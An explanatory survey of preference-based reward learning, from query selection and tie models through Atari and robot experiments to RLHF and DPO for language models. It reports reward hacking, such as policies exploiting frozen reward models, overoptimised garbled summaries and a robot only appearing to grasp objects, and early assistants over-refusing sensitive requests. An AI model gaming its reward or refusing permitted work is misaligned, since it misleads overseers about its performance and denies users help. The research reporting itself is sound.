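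They build on a 2020 rule by Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith, which finds the best behaviour under each of two plausible objectives and asks the rater to choose between the two behaviours. It picks the pair of objectives for which acting on the wrong one would reduce performance the most, taking into account how likely each is. The rule finds the best behaviour faster than information gain does, but the system has to work out the best behaviour for many candidate objectives, which is often impractical.

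Ellis and colleagues avoid that computation. The designer picks a measure of how similar two objectives are, such as how well each predicts the choices that the other would lead to in the robot's intended environment. The system then asks the query expected to leave the remaining candidates most similar by that measure. Information gain is a special case of this rule.

In one test, the system learned where to hold a spoon from questions about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient. The researchers then applied the learned objective to a different arm, the Jaco. In another, the system learned from questions about comments on a veterinary Reddit forum, and the researchers tested the objective on a philosophy forum. The new rule produced objectives closer to the true ones than information gain did, on every measure used in each test. But a program answered all the questions. In the text experiment,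 the true objectives were 50 random weightings of features such as reading level and sentiment, so the result doesn't show that the rule would capture a person's idea of good writing.

### Neural networks and random queries

Estimating information gain requires a sample of plausible objectives, which is easy to draw when the objective has four weights but hard when it is a neural network with thousands or more. An alternative that takes less computation is to train several networks on the same answers, each from a different random start, and ask about the pair of clips on which their predictions differ most. Like information gain, this difference is zero when the two clips are identical. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, though on some of their tasks it did worse than random queries.

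An even simpler rule is to pick the pair whose averaged prediction is closest to 50 percent, where entropy is highest. For pairs, this is equivalent to volume removal and has the same flaw.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested these rules on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each system started with 8 answers and then asked 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program gave the answers, roughly 5 to 15 percent of which were wrong.

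The study compared five ways for a system to track its uncertainty, one of them new. The new method confines the network's possible weights to 200 dimensions and maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over them. It updates this distribution after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The system can then draw as many plausible networks as it needs without training each one separately. The table shows how much choosing queries by information gain improved on choosing them at random, measured by the area under the curve of prediction quality.

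| How the system tracks uncertainty | Advantage over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve fitted around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter in 200 dimensions (new) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

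Choosing queries helped the five-network system most. The new method learned at least as well as the others overall, but it did almost as well with random queries as with chosen ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Better tracking of uncertainty seems to have helped it learn from whatever answers it received. It was also about five times as fast as the five-network system.

The two best methods improved on random queries when they selected queries by information gain, but not when they used disagreement or entropy.

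Zhou and Biyik also tried answers that crowd workers had given for an earlier dataset. None of the five systems predicted these well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest this is because the workers wanted different things, while each system learned a single objective. When they trained policies on the objectives learned from the simulated answers, the policies performed about equally well, however the system chose its queries.

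Actively selecting queries can make a large difference in smaller problems, as it did for the Gaussian process in the mini-golf experiment. It therefore seems most worthwhile when one person is teaching a system with few parameters and each answer is hard to get. For a large network trained on a crowd's answers, random queries are a reasonable default and the baseline for testing any cleverer rule.

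When people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the raters saw, so the selection rule also influences which errors the system makes.

### Ties, rankings and clip length

A rater who sees no difference between two options but has to pick one adds noise to the data. The simplest remedy is an "about equal" button, with each tie counting as half a choice for either option. Bıyık and colleagues instead include ties in the model, through a number δ that represents the smallest difference a rater can notice:

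P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + s(B) − s(A)))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the scores swapped. If δ is zero, ties never happen and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is 1, two options with equal scores tie 46 percent of the time, and options whose scores differ by 3 do so 10 percent of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close. In simulations, offering the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It also stopped volume removal from rating identical clips highest, although learning was still faster with information gain.

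A rater who answers "cannot compare" may find one clip safer and the other faster, and not know how to weigh safety against speed. Counting this answer as a tie would record the clips as equally good, which the rater never said. Christiano and colleagues left such pairs out of the data. This avoids false labels, but the system then learns least about the trade-offs that people find hardest.

A query can also contain more than two options. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies choices of the best of several, full rankings, and scaled comparisons, which also record how strongly the rater prefers one option. For a choice among several, the Bradley–Terry model extends to

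P(A) = e^(s(A)) / (sum of e^(s) over all the options)

Picking the best of four clips gives at most 2 bits of information, or half a bit per clip watched, the same as choosing between two. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. Ranking therefore gives more information for the time spent watching, but the rater has to keep four clips in mind and make several judgments, and a careless ranking puts several errors into the data at once.

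Clip length involves a similar trade-off. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses short segments because people's preferences between long trajectories are hard to collect reliably, but a short clip can end before the consequences of an action appear.

The order of the options can also bias the answers. Suppose a rater picks the first of two equally good clips 62 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this equals adding about 0.5 to the first clip's score. If the new policy's clip always comes first, the system will overestimate the new policy's score by that amount. Randomising the order prevents this but adds some noise. The program can also estimate the bias as one more parameter, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

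### Instructions and training

Training people to judge clips by summed reward or by regret influences their choices much more than rewording the query does. Participants trained by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made choices that closely followed the standard they had been taught. Training can therefore make raters' choices fit the assumption built into a program, without any change to the program.

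The effect did not always carry over to a new task. In a follow-up experiment, participants learned a standard in one setting and then had to apply it in another. For one standard, their choices in the new setting did not follow what they had learned. The researchers think the procedure may have been too tiring. Poor transfer could make training less useful, because a company would want to train its raters once and then give them many kinds of work.

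The researchers intend training to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't test whether it does so, because participants judged a game whose rules fixed the value of each outcome. No such rules exist for a real car ride or a piece of writing, and teaching raters what to look for there could change what they like.

Raters' answers can also depend on what they think the task is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they thought a machine would learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they considered proper. The system would then learn the objective those people want machines to follow, which may differ from the one that guides their own choices.

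## Acting on the learned objective, in robots and games

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on the learned objective's predicted rewards as if they were real ones. But the objective is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that raters have compared, and training steadily moves the policy's behaviour away from those clips. The systems that made the method work in games and simulated robotics therefore kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained.

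### Training the policy and the objective together

Christiano and colleagues ran the steps of the loop at the same time. The policy kept training on the latest objective while raters compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the program refitted the objective as their answers arrived.

Raters answered most often at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the rate of queries roughly halved each time the amount of training doubled. This schedule gave the policy a usable objective early and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later. On Atari games, the program fitted the objective to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

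The policy has to learn from rewards that keep changing, so the researchers chose algorithms that are robust to these changes. On the robot tasks, they also tuned a bonus that encourages the policy to vary its actions, because a policy that varies them too little can settle on one way of moving and adapt poorly when the objective changes.

The objective was the average of three neural networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time:

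P(A over B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Under the Bradley–Terry model alone, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, but a person can press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. If a rater does so and the model had given the chosen clip a 0.1 percent chance, the usual penalty would be 6.9. With the allowance for such mistakes, it is about 3.0, which is the maximum for any single answer.

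### Tests against a hidden score

To measure how well the loop works, the researchers used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid these functions from the system and used them only to grade the results. They also removed indirect clues by blacking out the score on the game screens and letting the simulation continue after a robot fell over, because ending it there would have signaled that falling is bad.

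Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. They were thus told to judge immediate outcomes, as the summed-reward model assumes. The instructions also defined success for each task. For the one-legged robot, contractors were to prioritize movement to the right and use height to break ties. The tests therefore measured how well comparisons can convey a goal already written down, which is easier than discovering what a person wants.

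With 700 human answers per task, the trained robots nearly matched robots trained on the real reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from a program that read the real reward, they did slightly better than robots trained on that reward directly. The researchers suggest that learning was easier because the learned objective rewarded behaviour that usually leads to real reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The instructions for Ant told raters to favour clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help. The human results are weaker evidence than the others, because each comes from a single training run and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the tasks.

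The Atari results, with 5,500 human answers per game, were more mixed. When a program answered in place of people, the policies matched or came close to those trained on the real score in Beam Rider and Pong. They also came close in Seaquest and Q*bert, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched the policies trained on the real score. Human answers usually worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. With human answers, the Q*bert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, training on human answers worked better than training on the real score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

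The researchers then taught behaviours for which no score existed, answering the queries themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons, making a simulated two-legged robot run on one leg took 800, and making the Enduro car stay level with other cars instead of passing them took about 1,300. The car stayed level much of the time but had trouble when the background changed.

An Atari run cost an estimated $25 in computing, and 5,000 answers cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of answers further would have saved little money.

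### Which parts of the loop mattered

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using a program to answer the queries. As described earlier, using comparisons instead of scores did not help on every task, and neither did selecting queries instead of picking them at random.

Replacing clips with single frames made the robots learn much less from the same number of answers. Longer clips provided more information per answer but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what a very short clip showed, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers used the shortest clips in that range.

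Collecting all the raters' answers at the start of training gave poor results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. The objective had been fitted to early play and captured only part of the real reward. A rater who saw those rallies could have preferred clips in which the policy won a point, but raters were no longer being asked to compare clips.

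### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can only cover behaviour that the policy happens to produce, which is a serious limit in games where points are rare. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by starting from recordings of an expert player, with three to nine games' worth for each of nine Atari titles. The policy first learned to imitate the expert. Raters then compared clips of the imitation, and the joint loop continued with up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play. In most of the experiments, a program, not a person, made the comparisons.

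About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The demonstrations helped most where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly and the policy easily surpassed the demonstrations.

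Ibarz and colleagues also compared their best results with those of the same algorithm trained on the real score. The learned objective led to higher scores in Pong and Private Eye and lower scores in the other seven games. The largest shortfall was in Seaquest, where the policy trained on the learned objective scored 500 and the one trained on the real score reached 12,400. The first policy never learned to surface the player's submarine for air. Comparisons contributed to this failure because they don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100.

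Training on human raters' answers gave clearly worse results than training on the program's answers in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The raters made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of answers, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to teach good habits. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, though the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. The same kind of help had improved results in Enduro a year earlier, so its effect depends on the game.

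### What happens when the comparisons stop

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether the objective has to keep changing by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies on them from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though the reward model no longer had to be learned, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the policy was reward hacking, meaning it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

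One cause was the timing of the learned rewards. The reward models' predictions matched the real score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. When comparisons continued, the exploit soon appeared in the clips, raters marked it down, and the next version of the objective no longer rewarded it. The real score did drop temporarily during joint training, but lasting reward hacking appeared only with frozen models. Correction through comparisons works only if raters can recognise the bad behaviour, which is usually easy in an Atari game.

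Later researchers kept the joint loop and reduced what it needs. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced the best-known successor, PEBBLE, in 2021. According to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), PEBBLE lets the robot practise without any reward before the first query, and it rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so old experience stays useful. PEBBLE is now a common baseline, but it can still fail when it has few human answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that PEBBLE struggled on a simulated window-opening task with 400 answers from five volunteers. A version that started from a rough hand-written reward and learned a correction to it succeeded more often. The volunteers' answers weren't fully independent of a numerical score, because the screen showed them each clip's total reward as a guide.

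Many tests replace people with a scripted teacher that has access to the real reward. *SPEAR* (2026) criticises this practice because preference learning is meant for tasks where no such reward is available.

### Physical robots

A physical robot would need 70 hours of real time to match the backflip policy's practice, and it would break things. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that early exploration can endanger the user, who has to stay involved throughout. Researchers working with physical robots therefore usually start from demonstrations and collect comparisons in batches or from a fixed set of recordings.

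Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used batches of comparisons to train a Franka robot arm on four household tasks. In each round, people compared pairs of full recordings, the program retrained the reward model and the policy, and the robot made new attempts for the next round. People compared each pair on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, and did not have to say which attempt was better overall. In the toast task, they wrote the criteria themselves.

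A single reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, takes the video and the name of any of the criteria and returns a score. The policy then learns by imitation instead of trial and error. It trains on every recorded attempt, good or bad, together with that attempt's scores, and learns which movements go with which scores. When the robot is in use, its operator requests high scores.

The table gives success rates from about 20 attempts per task. The second method used one overall preference per pair and had three to six times as many pairs as the first. This gave both methods a similar number of answers, except in the shorts task, where matching the number would have cost too much. There, the second method had 1,336 overall preferences, while the first had 239 pairs judged on ten criteria each. The third method only imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

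| Task | Pairs compared | Several criteria | One overall preference | Imitating successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate a piece of toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold a pair of shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The bowl task favours the new method, because an overall preference doesn't specify which of three bowls someone wants this time. Without that task, the averages are 73, 39 and 40 percent, so most of the advantage remains. Torne and colleagues think that overall preferences are too ambiguous for long tasks. For example, one attempt at plating toast might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. With separate criteria, the rater doesn't have to weigh one fault against the other, but somebody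 still has to do so when choosing which scores to request.

Other systems get comparisons without asking anyone a question. In *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched a robot plug in cables and took over when it was about to fail. The program treats the operator's movement as preferred to the one the robot would have made from the same position. The objective learned from these comparisons nudges the robot's planned movements towards higher scores, while the robot's original policy stays fixed. Two penalties in training limit the size of the nudges and keep them close to zero where the robot already moves like an expert.

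With 50 recorded episodes per task, each containing two to five seconds of correction, the success rate on four plug-in tasks rose from 69 to 90.5 percent. Training the policy to imitate the same corrections reached 84.5 percent. The two results differ by 12 successes in 200 attempts, which could be chance, so the corrections themselves probably account for most of the gain.

Corrections can also make the joint loop usable on physical robots again, because the person who supplies the comparisons is there to prevent accidents. *OHP-RL* (2026) converts an operator's interventions into comparisons while a robot learns to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a related method averaged 82.5 percent success on five tasks, compared with 58.0 percent for an earlier method that also used interventions.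 Training took about an hour, and the operator was in control for 32 percent of the steps instead of 47 percent.

Comparisons also help train general reward models, again without raters. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) built one from over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. It generated the comparisons automatically by pairing successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one, and normal videos with partly rewound ones. When the reward model learned only from estimates of progress, its ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts scored 0.31 for agreement with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. A robot arm trained on the model's rewards went from 20 to 85 percent success on one task within 45 minutes. However, a reward model trained this way learns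 mainly whether a robot completed the task, and much less about how people would like it done.

Some training described as preference-based uses ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. In *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, a single expert rated each peel on a scale. Training on these ratings improved the quality of the robot's peeling by up to 40 percent.

### Advantages that other fields lack

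Games and simulated robots suit this method unusually well. In simulation, a policy can easily gather experience and fail millions of times without hurting anyone, and researchers can repeat a whole experiment with one part removed. Physical robots lack much of this advantage.

The clips are also short and usually show what matters. A rater can see within two seconds whether a spaceship was hit, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person can answer about 750 such queries an hour. Few other subjects let people judge outcomes so quickly. Raters can still be misled, as when a robot that OpenAI trained to grasp objects merely looked, from the camera's angle, as if it were grasping them.

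Finally, the researchers had a known score to check against. With it, a program could replace human raters in thousands of queries, and the researchers could detect the reward hacking in Hero, where the predicted reward alone would have looked like steady improvement. The backflip had no such score, so they could check it only by watching the robot.

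## Language models

People need longer to read two answers than to watch two short clips of a game, and a helpful reply has no hidden score, as a game does. But developers of language models start from a much better position. A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which it learns to do from a vast collection of text before anyone compares its answers. Raters can therefore choose between readable answers from the first query, whereas a robot's early movements are uncontrolled.

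Training the policy also requires no simulator. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score.

The backflip robot had to learn a new skill from comparisons, whereas a language model already has a wide range of abilities, and comparisons mostly influence which of them it uses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

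### The three stages

The usual procedure has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. Supervised training. Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
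2. Reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked several answers from best to worst. The researchers took a copy of the supervised model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fitted it with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated anything at this stage.

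Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

The third stage needs the most computing resources. The usual algorithm at the time was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. According to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, PPO involves four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and a model that estimates how good each token was. Some newer algorithms omit the last model to save memory.

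### What the KL penalty does

The frozen copy is there to calculate a penalty. In the third stage, the policy is trained to maximise the average, over prompts and its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy writes that answer with probability π(y|x), and the frozen copy with probability π₀(y|x). The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the frozen copy. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write some answer, the logarithm is 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

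The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible. The frozen copy produces A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and the reward model scores B one point higher.

| β | How often the best policy writes B |
|---|---|
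| 1 | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty shifts the balance between the answers, while a weak one lets a single point of reward wipe out A entirely.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into one style of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model has seen. In the Atari experiments, a steady supply of new comparisons corrected the reward model as the policy changed. Developers of language models often collect comparisons in large batches, so between batches they rely partly on the penalty to limit the reward model's errors.

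Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts text.

### Pushing the reward model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In an earlier project on the same task, raters had liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, but the researchers thought these summaries were poor. This time they trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

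The team collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons reached about 70 percent, or 65 percent after a correction for its longer summaries.

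It isn't clear how much of the gain came from using comparisons, because the researchers could not afford to have the raters spend the same amount of time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The raters spent thousands of hours on the project. The computing was also expensive, with reinforcement learning for the larger model taking about 320 GPU-days.

To test how far they could trust the reward model, the researchers then trained a series of policies against an early version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less while the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the overoptimised policies summarised a complaint about a broken fridge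 with the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". It summarised posts about learning gymnastics and about a worker who watched Netflix all day in much the same way, and often finished with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the gist of each post, which may be part of why the reward model gave them high scores.

ROUGE, a standard hand-designed score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, was a worse guide to quality than the reward model. When the researchers picked summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on comparisons. The reward models agreed with raters 62 percent of the time on the latter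 summaries.

Within two years, OpenAI had moved from summaries to instructions of every kind, where it is much less obvious what a good answer is.

### Raters who partly agree

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, whereas two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every query had been equally hard, that rate would mean each rater picked the more popular answer about 84 percent of the time.

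Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the contractors who rated its training data. They divided these raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the held-out raters 69.6 percent of the time. The small drop suggests that the contractors shared a standard, but it gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people unlike them.

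Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors who rated the responses had to guess from the text what the customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as a model aligned with a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than with human values in general. The instructions also changed during the project. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, raters prioritized helpfulness while producing the training data, but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

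Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The fairest comparison is with the model trained only to imitate written answers, which InstructGPT beat about 73 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

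Agreement was lower at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63 percent of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. The team mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for their choices. About 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the early data. Training still worked with about 160,000 comparisons, which suggests that a reward model can average out a good deal of disagreement if it has enough data.

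### New comparisons every week

The crowd workers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected these comparisons in three rounds. In the first, the replies came from a model not trained on comparisons. In the second, the system usually wrote 16 replies at a time and used a reward model to select which to show. In the third, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, had the workers talk with it, added the new choices to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks.

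The purpose was to collect comparisons between very good replies, because reinforcement learning produces such replies and a reward model trained on few of them can't score them reliably. Very good replies are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74 percent of choices from the first round, 70 percent from the second and 67 percent from the third.

To test whether the new data were better or just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round and the other on the same number split evenly across all three rounds. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with what happened in Atari games when comparisons stopped. However, the second policy's data came from both weekly retraining and the simpler method of choosing the best of 16 replies, so the experiment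 doesn't separate their effects. The workers may also have become better at the job over time.

Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The worst of OpenAI's overoptimised summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but they fit the idea that stopping training early can limit the drift as well as a penalty can.

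Harmlessness proved harder to teach than helpfulness. To collect harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad replies and picked the more harmful of each pair. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but included few thoughtful responses to harmful requests, so a policy could easily score well by refusing. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive. For example, they advised users to seek therapy at the first sign of displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Later that year, Anthropic stopped using human labels for harm.

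### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

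r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · ln( π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β · ln( π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x) )

A policy therefore implies a reward for every answer, based on how much more likely the answer has become since the start. In the two-answer example with β at 1, the probability of B rose from 20 to 40.5 percent and that of A fell from 80 to 59.5 percent. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, and their difference of 1 is the gap in reward that produced the shift.

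The developer puts this difference into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it explains the raters' choices.

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In the experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

DPO's main advantage over PPO is simplicity. Training uses two models instead of four and doesn't require the policy to generate any answers. People preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither had trained on, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36 percent of the time, and PPO's 26 percent of the time. The evidence for dialogue was weaker, because the only PPO-trained model the researchers could find did no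 better than one without that training. None of the models had more than about 6 billion parameters.

The basic version of DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, usually written by an earlier model, so it gets no feedback from raters on the answers it is learning to write. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) treats this as the main difference between offline methods and online ones, which can keep asking for preferences during training. DPO also has no separate reward model to score answers to new prompts or to combine with other rewards. Because its loss depends only on a difference between the two answers, the loss can fall when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves when training goes too far, and wondered whether a slight decline in performance late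 in one of their own runs was overoptimisation.

DPO has since become a standard tool, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with greater stability as well as simplicity. Developers can also combine it with reinforcement learning. To train a model that searches for information, *CAFE* (2026) uses five cycles, each with 100 steps of reinforcement learning followed by one round of a DPO-style update. The pairs come from the model's recent attempts, so they reflect its current behaviour, and no person compares them.

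### Where the rewards come from now

Human comparisons now share the work with three other sources of reward.

| Source | What judges the answer | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A person | Helpfulness and style |
| AI-judged comparisons | A language model following written principles | Harmful requests |
| Rubrics | A language model marking an answer against a list of criteria | Open-ended tasks |
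| Automatic checks | A program | Mathematics and code |

AI-judged comparisons change the method the least. A language model replaces the human rater in picking the better of two answers, and the rest of the loop can stay the same. Anthropic's researchers introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harm with a short list of principles. They wanted to eliminate their earlier assistant's evasive answers, make the assistant's standards easier to inspect, and be able to change those standards without collecting new human feedback each time.

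An AI judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67 to 70 percent of the time, and the raters agreed among themselves 65 percent of the time. But GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did, unless conciseness was also a criterion in its instructions. The person who writes the instructions therefore has influence over the learned objective that the raters used to have.

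Anthropic's written principles have grown into a long document, a new constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026. The company calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so that the company doesn't rely solely on human feedback. In its model summaries from autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) says the later stages of training for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 aim to make the models' behaviour match the constitution. The training data include material from users and text generated by other models. Anthropic doesn't mention pairwise comparisons by people in the summaries.

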